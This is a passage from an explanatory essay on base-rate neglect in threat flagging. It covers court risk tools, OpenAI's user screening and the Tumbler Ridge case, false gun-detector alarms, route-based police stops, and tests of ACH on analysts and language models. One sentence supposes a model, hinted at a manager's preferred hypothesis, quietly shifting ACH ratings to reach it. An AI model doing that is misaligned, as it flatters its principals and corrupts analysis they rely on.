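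These base rates come from defendants whom judges released. If judges keep the most dangerous people in jail, the rate among all defendants is higher and a tool doesn't need to be as good. Pollanen replies that doubling the base rate to 6% would lower the required ratio only to about 16. Pollanen also argues that if detained people are far more dangerous, judges must be able to identify them without a tool. This second argument is less convincing, because judges may have detained them partly because of the tool's score.

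### How heavier policing weakens the evidence

Pollanen's argument that a high score is weaker evidence in a heavily policed group rests on a simplified model with two groups and the following assumptions:

- The same share of each group will commit violence.
- The tool counts markers on a person's record and flags anyone who has enough of them.
- People who will commit violence have each marker equally often in both groups.
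- People who will not commit violence have each marker more often in the heavily policed group.
- The markers are independent of one another once we know a person's group and whether they will be violent.

Pollanen's numerical example relaxes the last assumption by letting ten markers correlate moderately:

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| How often harmless people have each marker | 15% | 35% |
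| Recall | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision at a base rate of 3% | 64% | 11% |

In this example, the markers are a little over twice as common among harmless people in the more policed group, but false alarms are 13 times as common. Small differences compound because the tool counts many markers. If the markers are independent, the ratio between the groups' false-positive rates grows roughly exponentially with the number of markers.

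The result Pollanen calls a "surveillance ceiling" is a comparison between groups, not a fixed limit on precision. For example, if the ten markers were independent and the tool flagged only people who had all of them, its likelihood ratio in the more policed group would be above 700. However, it would find only about 2% of the people who go on to commit violence.

The most doubtful assumption is that violent people have the same markers in both groups, since heavier policing should add to their records too. When Pollanen raised the frequency of each marker among violent people in the more policed group from 68% to 75%, the gap in precision shrank from about sixfold to fivefold.

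The Broward County data fit the model. Black defendants averaged 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants and had 2.9 times the false-positive rate (14.2% versus 4.9%). This doesn't prove that policing caused the gap, because the groups may differ in other ways. The outcome in the data is also an arrest, and the chance of an arrest depends on how closely the police are watching.

### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

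Courts use these tools on people police have already arrested, but an AI company that looks for violent users has to screen everyone who talks to its chatbot. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company screens ChatGPT users. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), flag conversations. Trained staff review the flags in context and pass the most serious cases on for a more detailed investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

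In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI detected the account of a future mass killer. Human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police, but OpenAI banned the account without making a referral. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon. According to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home on 10 February 2026. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack. After the police released her name,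 OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account.

Other details come from unnamed people who spoke to the press. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police.

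The lawsuits make stronger allegations, which no court has yet tested. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Claims Journal (2026), plaintiffs allege that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the safety team recommended a referral and that leaders vetoed it. They also allege that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, controlled the decision. British Columbia, which filed its own suit in September 2026, alleges that Altman was among the leaders who overruled the team. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the accusation that executives put the company's public image before public safety.

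OpenAI disputes much of this. Jason Kwon, one of its executives, told reporters that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. The company maintains that its reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. It asked the courts to dismiss the suits on 7 December 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports. OpenAI argued that it does not have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers support its claim that the chatbot resisted her, but they would also have been a warning sign if many of the refusals came before the ban.

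Outsiders cannot yet judge how specific the conversations were. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December a federal judge rejected a blanket request to seal the conversations quoted in the court papers, but postponed a decision on the complete logs.

### A lower threshold for telling the police

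OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company now recognised that a dangerous user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

O'Leary's letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". Global News asked for the exact date but got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI loosened the criteria before the shooting, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. Solomon said afterwards that OpenAI would now review its earlier cases using the new criteria. BetaKit reported his claim in *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, but OpenAI did not confirm it to BetaKit.

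OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that it did not say how many led to arrests or charges, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI publishes an exact count of its child-safety reports, 126,597 in the first half of 2026, on its *Trust & transparency* page. It has promised a report on violence and other safety issues for early 2027. To show how often referrals are right, that report would have to include the cases in which police found nothing.

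The outcomes of a few referrals are public. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

In Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today, describes what followed. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police learned from the woman that he had been harassing her by phone and on social media. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written death threats, and received eight years' probation. According to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026), he had told ChatGPT that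 he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none.

The Florida police received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that the replies were also missing in that case. Without the replies, investigators may find it harder to tell a plan from a story or a role-play.

We can't tell from these cases how precise the referrals are, because a referral that leads to an arrest makes the news and a false alarm, such as a report about somebody writing a crime novel, usually doesn't. Other companies provide even less information. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so.

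### An invented example

OpenAI has not published enough to calculate the precision of its flags, but an example with invented numbers shows how hard the task is. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 will carry out a mass attack in the next year. An automated system flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the others. It raises about 10,000 false flags alongside the 90 correct ones, so its precision is about 0.9%.

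This system would have a likelihood ratio of 90,000, far above the 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimates for the courts' tools. Its precision is still low because the base rate is 1 in 10 million. A system with COMPAS's ratio of 4.3 would have to flag more than two million users for each attacker it found.

Flags with low precision at this stage can still be useful, because reviewers and the police can gather more evidence before anyone is arrested. The table continues the example with invented rates for both steps. The reviewers keep 90% of the flagged attackers and 10% of the other flagged users. The police then find a record of violence or weapons for half of the attackers and 2% of the other users who remain.

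| Stage | Attackers left | Other users left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the automated system | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by reviewers | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Known to police for violence or weapons | about 40 | 20 | 67% |

Like any second check, each step helps only if it adds new evidence. OpenAI's reviewers can read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time, which should help if they have time. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

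The police may know things that the company cannot. The Wall Street Journal reports that officers in Tumbler Ridge had visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A referral in June 2025 would have let the police combine that knowledge with the chats. This is a strong argument for referring some users whom the company thinks are probably harmless. But the police already knew that she was troubled and that there had been guns in her home, so it is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

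Many of the 10,000 flags that wrongly predict a mass attack would still point to another serious problem. Some would concern people who are stalking a former partner, planning to kill a relative or close to suicide. If a tenth of the 10,000 people were a danger to themselves or someone else, about 11% of all flags would concern a serious problem. In the Florida case, for example, nobody knows whether the man would have killed his former girlfriend, but he was already harassing her.

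The response can also be milder than an arrest, such as a welfare check, in which police or health workers visit someone to see whether they and the people around them are safe. If they visited every user flagged in the example, they would make about 112 visits for each future attacker they met. Many people would accept that many visits, but not that many arrests, for a chance to stop a mass shooting.

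Welfare checks also have drawbacks. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause families. A visit by armed officers to someone in crisis can go badly wrong, and the officers may not discover a plan from a polite conversation at the door. If users learn that angry messages can bring the police, some may stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help. How strong the response should be at a given probability of violence depends on how these drawbacks compare with the harm it might prevent.

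At 200 referrals a quarter, OpenAI would make about 800 a year, far fewer than the number of flags in the example. Even if those referrals included all 100 of the example's hypothetical attackers, only one in eight would concern a future mass attacker. The rest could be justified only by other dangers they revealed.

### Why one flag looks decisive afterwards

In the invented example, 90 of the 100 attackers had set off a flag, so after nine attacks in ten, journalists could report that the company had received a warning. Yet each warning had a less than 1% chance of being right when it arrived. People can easily overlook this after an attack, because journalists report the attacker's flag but not the other 10,000.

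Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. An investigation can strengthen it by bringing together details that nobody had seen side by side. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, reporters found that the shooter had made a Roblox game simulating a mass shooting and had posted pictures of herself at a gun range. Together with the chats and the police visits, these look like an obvious warning. Before the attack, however, one company had the game, another had the chats and the police had the records of their visits. Many harmless people also post pictures from gun ranges.

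Even allowing for hindsight, OpenAI may have made the wrong decision. If The Wall Street Journal's sources are right, some employees saw the danger eight months before anyone was hurt. How strong a warning their concern was depends on how often they were equally concerned about other users. If they had urged leaders to report 20 accounts that year and one belonged to a future killer, each account would have had a 5% chance of being the killer's, compared with 0.05% if they had urged leaders to report 2,000.

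O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today has a similar weakness, because everyone at the company now knows what the account's owner did. A fairer test would have reviewers who did not know the case apply the new criteria to this account and several hundred others that the company flagged in mid-2025. The new criteria would look like a clear improvement if the reviewers referred this account and five others, but not if they also referred half of the rest. The review of old cases that Solomon described could provide these numbers if OpenAI carried it out and published the results.

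### A bag of crisps

OpenAI may have been wrong to withhold a warning from the police. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the police acted on a warning that school officials had already rejected. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside the school after football practice when a gun detector made by Omnilert misidentified his bag of crisps as a weapon. The detector searches security camera video using computer vision, a type of AI that recognises objects in images. It is not a language model and has no information about a student's record or intentions.

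The school district's security staff checked the alert, saw no gun and cancelled it. The principal, who did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him, but found no weapon.

If a district's cameras raise one false alarm a week during a 36-week school year and record a student with a gun once in ten years, 360 of every 361 alarms are false. A quick look at the picture can rule out most of the false ones, as it did in Baltimore County, but there the police received the original alarm without the correction. A detector that alerts several people needs to send every cancellation to all of them, and before setting off, the police should ask whether anyone has checked the picture.

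### Stopping drivers for their routes

US Border Patrol also uses automated flags to decide whom to stop, but it bases them on records of where people drive. Cameras read number plates using image recognition, and a predictive algorithm searches the resulting location histories for journeys it classifies as suspicious. Public descriptions give no sign that a language model makes the decision. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, credits Associated Press reporters with discovering the programme.

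Laperruque also cites the case of a woman on a road trip through several states in September 2025. An officer who said he was with the FBI pulled her over and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious. The American Civil Liberties Union has listed similar stops by Border Patrol or police in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin.

A driving pattern is much harder to check than a picture of a supposed gun. Security staff could see that the student was holding a bag of crisps, but a route doesn't show why someone took it. A driver who crosses several states and turns back the next day may be smuggling drugs, visiting a parent or delivering furniture. Officers therefore do much of the checking by stopping the car, so innocent drivers have to go through a stop before officers find out that the flag was wrong.

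Suppose that 1 in 10,000 drivers on a road is smuggling, and that the flagged pattern is 50 times as common among smugglers as among other drivers. About 1 flagged driver in 200 would then be a smuggler. To find out whether the pattern is just as common among people with family on both sides of the border, the agency would have to count how often innocent drivers follow such routes. It cannot learn this from its records of past seizures, because they leave out everyone officers stopped and found to be innocent. The records may also overrepresent the roads that officers watch most closely, which is the problem Pollanen describes for defendants' records.

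The way officers explain the stops makes them harder to evaluate. According to Laperruque, police have hidden the role of these flags through "parallel construction", in which they give a different account of how a case began. The true reasons emerged only when drivers asked questions or cases came to court. If an officer records a flagged driver's stop as a response to a minor traffic offence, the record omits the flag. Neither a judge nor the agency's analysts can then count how many flags led police to stop an innocent driver. An accurate count would need a record of every flag that led to a stop, made before the officer knows what is in the car.

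## Do structured analytic techniques correct these errors?

Intelligence analysts often have to judge alarming reports they can't quickly check, so agencies teach them structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures meant to make their reasoning explicit and less biased. Language models are now starting to do parts of this work, so it matters whether the techniques correct base rate neglect and false pattern detection in either people or models.

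### What US agencies use and require

Agencies were cautious about language models at first. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by US and Australian policy institutes, found that managers in both countries' services had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents.

The CIA's plans now go much further. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports an April speech by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis. The planned tools would help analysts draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's standards, assist with triage and flag trends for people to review. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the agency has already used AI to produce a report with no human involvement. However, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article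 in the CIA's own journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

The standards come from Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to National Intelligence University, Congress ordered reviews of analysts' methods in 2004, after the 9/11 attacks and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The directive followed in 2007. ODNI, which oversees all US intelligence agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. The directive requires analysts to explain their uncertainty and to assess plausible alternative explanations, particularly when an unlikely event could do great harm. It also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "very unlikely" (5% to 20%) and "almost certain" (95% to 99%).

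The directive's lowest probability term, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so an analyst who thinks a threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real has no term for that probability. The directive also never mentions base rates. A model that checks drafts against the directive could approve a draft that covers three alternatives in the correct vocabulary but omits how rare the most alarming one is.

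### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is among the best-known structured techniques. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and then looking only for support. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
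2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.
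6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future events that would support or undermine them.

Suppose a company's detector flags an employee's account for an unusually large download. The analyst considers three explanations and rates four items of evidence:

| Evidence | Theft by the employee | Ordinary work | Outsider with a stolen password |
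|---|---|---|---|
| The download happened at 3 a.m. | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| The files belonged to another team | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| The download went to the employee's own laptop, at home | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| The employee had a row with a manager last week | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of negative ratings | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Nothing counts against theft, so it ranks first, with the other two explanations tied behind it.

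The matrix does not include how often each explanation turns out to be true. Suppose the company has investigated 10,000 alerts about large downloads and found 10 thefts, 10 stolen passwords and 9,980 cases of ordinary work. The next table adds those figures and invented estimates of how often each item of evidence appears under each explanation. Multiplying the four percentages in a column gives the chance of seeing all four items together, if the items are independent within each explanation.

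| | Theft by the employee | Ordinary work | Outsider with a stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download at 3 a.m. | 40% | 4% | 60% |
| Another team's files | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Own laptop, at home | 80% | 80% | 2% |
| Row with a manager | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| All four together | 3.2% | 0.016% | 0.03% |
| Probability if all three start out equally likely | 98.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Probability with the company's base rates | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |

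The evidence is 200 times as likely under theft as under ordinary work, but ordinary work was 998 times as common to begin with, so it is still about five times as likely as theft. Leaving out the base rate changes the directive's term for the likelihood of theft from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". A 17% chance of theft may well justify an investigation, but not treating the employee as a thief. Theft would be the more likely explanation only if the company had found more than one theft for every 200 cases of ordinary work.

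Adding the base rate as a fifth row would not fix the count, because a single row can subtract at most two points, however rare the hypothesis is. An analyst might rate "only 1 in 1,000 of these alerts is a theft" as −2 for theft, −2 for a stolen password and +2 for ordinary work. Theft and ordinary work would then tie at −2.

The count also discards useful evidence. In this example, a recent row is four times as common among thieves as among people doing ordinary work, but ACH ignores it because nobody rated it inconsistent with any hypothesis. The choice between −1 and −2 is also subjective. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against B. All three give A a total of −5. The first analyst uses −2 freely and gives B −6, the second uses it sparingly and gives B −3, and the third gives B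 −5. The first therefore prefers A, the second prefers B, and the third calls it a tie.

The word "consistent" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, or only that the two seem to fit. Someone who rates by fit is judging by resemblance, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did with Tom W. A British handbook quoted by Mandel and colleagues avoids some of this ambiguity by telling analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. To apply Bayes' rule, analysts would still need to combine their answers with the base rates.

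### Tests on human analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half received their scheduled ACH training before the experiment and had to use the technique. The other half received the training afterward and could reason however they liked.

Every analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. The analysts read how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing, were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes, in the same order.

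| | ACH | No set technique | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 | 0 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | 100% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Correlation between ratings of each clue's usefulness and its real value | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points. The ACH group's error was larger than the other group's, but with only 25 people in each, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The experiment therefore provides no evidence that ACH improved accuracy, and only weak evidence that it reduced accuracy.

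ACH made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful, but analysts in the ACH group who rated the clues well were no more accurate than the rest of that group. In the other group, better ratings did go with greater accuracy. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH directs analysts' attention to one item of evidence at a time and then gives them only a crude count for combining the items.

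The analysts had the base rates, but the published results do not show how much weight they gave them. Anyone who used all 12 clues perfectly but neglected the base rates, treating the tribes as equally common, would have given the smallest tribe a 36% probability instead of 8%, making it the most likely of the four.

The problem was also tidier than real intelligence work. It supplied the hypotheses and the evidence, so it could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Mandel and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on a clear problem is unlikely to help with a murky one. That argument is reasonable for combining evidence, but less convincing for listing hypotheses.

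Other experiments have had mixed results. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research institute RAND, reviews several. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only in people with no intelligence background. In other research, appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in their original view. In Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment, ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order of evidence.

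Artner and colleagues also ran a pilot review of 63 US intelligence products from 2013 and 2014. Eighteen showed some use of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios, and none visibly used ACH. The products that used a technique generally covered a wider range of outcomes, but a paper built around alternative scenarios does this almost by definition. The reviewers did not check whether any of the judgments proved correct.

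The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a review by a committee of US scientists, had already objected that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) ignores base rates, giving no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. It also warned that adding unlikely hypotheses to the list can make the favourite look better than it is. The committee recommended that analysts learn probability theory and state numerical probabilities, and that agencies test their methods under realistic conditions.

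### What defenders say

Supporters of structured techniques also cite benefits besides accuracy. According to Artner and colleagues, a written procedure shows readers how analysts reached a conclusion, helps groups find exactly where they disagree, and prompts analysts to consider outcomes they might have overlooked. Supporters also argue that it is unfair to judge scenarios as predictions, because agencies use them to prepare officials for several futures. Many analysts complain that the techniques take too long, but supporters answer that early effort saves editing time later.

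In the download example, a matrix could let a reviewer who knows that the employee works with a team in another time zone challenge the −1 for the 3 a.m. download. That would be hard if the analyst had written only "probably theft". A matrix can also help with false patterns, because it makes the analyst ask whether each clue fits an innocent explanation equally well. But somebody still has to count how often each clue occurs among harmless people. The matrix also omits the base rate, so it does not prompt a reviewer to ask about it.

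Language models could make the records fuller. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that AI tools keep a searchable log of the hypotheses an analyst considered and how the analyst weighed the sources, since finished reports usually leave these out. It reports no test of whether such logs help reviewers find mistakes. Language models also carry a risk, because they can fill in a neat matrix in seconds, and Edmondson's *Judgment Under tempo* argues that digital systems that reward speed and legibility can make restraint in judgment harder to sustain.

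### When a language model follows the procedure

Prompts that tell a model to perform ACH are easy to find, as are demonstrations of the result. For example, *ICD 203 tradecraft standards* (2026), a page on a personal website, assesses a claim about the wording of ICD 203. It sets out three hypotheses, a matrix, a self-audit and a conclusion of "Likely (55-80%)". A single worked example cannot show how often the method gives the right answer, however professional its format looks. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit treats as an open research question how to verify that a model even complies with the directive.

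*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment. The researchers removed the conclusions from 988 cases, drawn from sources such as accident investigations, financial analyses and reports on computer failures, and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Some runs also gave the models structured analytic skills, including ACH. The effects varied by model, so a team can't assume that adding ACH to a prompt will improve its own model's hypotheses.

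Another language model graded the answers on qualities such as grounding in the facts, breadth and usefulness. None of the criteria measured whether the tested model gave each hypothesis the right probability. A list that included theft, ordinary work and a stolen password could score well even if the tested model treated all three as equally common.

In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026), Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty tested a different kind of structure on a problem closer to threat assessment. They gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. In one condition the model developed hypotheses freely, and in the other it followed a fixed series of steps modelled on how analysts make sense of documents. They compared its answers with an answer key and with earlier work by untrained people recruited online.

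| | Facts fully captured | Hypotheses fully captured, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-4, working freely | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 5 | 3 |

The steps made GPT-4 record more of the facts but halved the number of hypotheses it captured in full. This was a preliminary study of one old model on one set of documents, so the numbers may not apply to current systems. Because the documents contained a plot and the scoring rewarded finding it, a model that reported terrorist plots everywhere could have done well. Measuring false patterns would require similar sets of documents about people who were planning nothing.

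In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), three security analysts accepted or rejected models' answers about cyberattacks. They accepted the stronger models' answers more often, particularly when the models had followed a standard workflow. This doesn't show that the workflow improved accuracy, because a procedure might make an answer easier to believe without making it more correct.

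Related procedures had mixed results. AIDA's separate challenger and judge removed false alarms but did not find more attacks. Xiao and Yu's instruction to look for contrary evidence helped some models but made another less accurate.

The choice of model also matters, because the most accurate models in Allen and Peterson's test were often the easiest to sway with a hint about the result the user wanted. A model given a hint about which hypothesis the manager prefers could reach it by changing a few ratings in an ACH matrix from −2 to −1, and each change would be defensible by itself.

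### Reading harm as hostility

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, published 30 November 2026) replicated three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and colleagues had run with people in 2022. One concerned a judgment that intelligence analysts often have to make, whether a harmful event was deliberate. It described a military incident, varied the number of deaths and asked whether the other side had acted with hostile intent. The other two tested whether people take more risks to avoid losses, and whether they think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary.

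When GPT-4o simulated people with different backgrounds deciding alone, its answers matched the human pattern in all three experiments. When it simulated groups, the treatment moved its answers in the same direction as people's in five of six comparisons. Discussion did not significantly reduce the biases in the human groups, whether the members were equals or advisers to a leader, so it is not obvious that having simulated analysts discuss a case would correct them.

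Zhu and colleagues want to use models to decide which experiments to run on people, so they count a close match between model and human responses as a success. An agency that wants less biased advice has reason to be wary of such a match. The death toll is a vivid cue, and a model that responds to it as people do may classify an accident as hostile because it killed many people.

However, the result does not show that the model was wrong. Deliberate attacks may kill more people than accidents do, and if so, a high death toll is some evidence of intent. The study measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way people's did, and it had no correct probability to compare them with. In the main comparisons, GPT-4o was also instructed to answer as a particular person, so its answers may show how well it imitates people more than how it would judge a case as an analyst's assistant.

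### The missing test

No controlled test has measured whether a language model that follows ACH, or an analyst working with one, weighs the base rate correctly. The published experiments measure hypothesis quality, coverage of an answer key, acceptance by analysts, or similarity to people.

Researchers could easily turn Mandel and colleagues' tribe problem into such a test. They would give it to a model with and without ACH, then repeat the test with the population shares of the smallest and largest tribes swapped and everything else the same. The correct probability for the originally smallest tribe would rise from 8% to 54%. A model that ignored the base rate would answer 36% both times. A harder version would set one tribe's share at 1 in 1,000, to match conditions in an alert queue.

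### Starting from a reference class

A more direct remedy for base rate neglect is to start with a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and ask what share of them were real threats. The analyst then adjusts that figure for what is unusual about the current case. In the tribe problem, an analyst who ignored all 12 clues and copied the population shares would have had an average error of about 10 points, less than half that of the analysts who took part. Copying the base rate cannot rank alerts, but it is a much better starting point than the details of the case.

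Analysts need to choose the class carefully, because a narrow class already includes some of the evidence. In the download example, the company could count only the alerts about downloads at 3 a.m. It would find 4 thefts, 6 stolen passwords and about 399 cases of ordinary work, so the starting probability of theft would be about 1% instead of 0.1%. Adding the other three items of evidence would give 17%, as before, but counting the 3 a.m. download again would raise the result to 66%. A model that looks up a base rate therefore needs to report exactly which cases the rate covers.

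Analysts can learn to do this kind of calculation. Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mandel in which intelligence analysts were trained in Bayesian reasoning using tree diagrams of whole-number counts. The training improved their probability judgments. The method is similar to the natural frequency format that helped Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students.

### Adjusting and averaging

Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. They first adjusted each person's four probabilities by as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15, a 35% reduction, and almost eliminated the difference between the ACH group and the others. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61% below the original.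 Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people.

Those gains are less impressive than they sound. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an average error of about 13 points, which is smaller than the typical analyst's error even after the adjustment. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by about as much as averaging the analysts' answers, since both pull the result towards 25%. But only averaging the analysts' answers improved the ranking of the tribes, so their judgments contained some real information.

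A pull towards equal shares does harm when threats are rare. If an analyst in the download example gave theft 60%, ordinary work 50% and a stolen password 40%, the adjustment would produce about 43%, 33% and 23%. These sum to 100% before rounding, but theft would still rank first, far above its correct probability of 17%. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, so it can't correct base rate neglect that every analyst shares. One careless answer can also dominate the average. If two analysts say 0.1% and a third says 10%, the average is 3.4%, while the median is 0.1%.

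Averaging works best when the judgments are independent, which is hard to arrange with language models. Repeated answers from one model tend to share mistakes because they come from the same training. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests on security alerts, a majority vote across three investigations by the same model still missed more than half of the attacks. A team should gain more from averaging the judgments of different models, or of a model and an analyst who has not yet seen its answer.

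### Keeping score

Whichever of these methods an agency uses, it can tell whether its own analysts or models are improving only if it records their probabilities and checks them against what happened. Mandel and colleagues describe two such checks. A study of Canadian intelligence forecasts found that they were accurate but too cautious, and that moving them closer to 0% or 100% would have removed much of the error. In the United States, Stastny and Lehner found that forecasts from a classified prediction market were substantially more accurate than those analysts had made in the usual way on the same questions.

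In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Traders can see the current price and have a reason to correct it if they know better. The US market therefore combined averaging, feedback and scoring, and the comparison does not show which helped most.

Both examples concern questions that analysts ordinarily forecast, and neither method transfers easily to rare threats. If an analyst says 60% when the right answer is 1%, moving the probability towards the extremes would raise it further. A contract that pays $1 if a 1 in 1,000 event happens is worth a tenth of a cent, so traders gain almost nothing by correcting a price of one cent, which is ten times too high. For an alert queue, a team would do better to check calibration on a large sample of similar cases, which would also supply the reference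 class for the next alert.

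## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Organisations that use AI agents mostly rely on people to catch the agents' errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. But people who review a machine's alarms make predictable mistakes. They miss more threats when threats are rare, they may stop responding to alarms that have often been false, and they sometimes accept the machine's answer when other evidence contradicts it.

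### Rare threats are easier to miss

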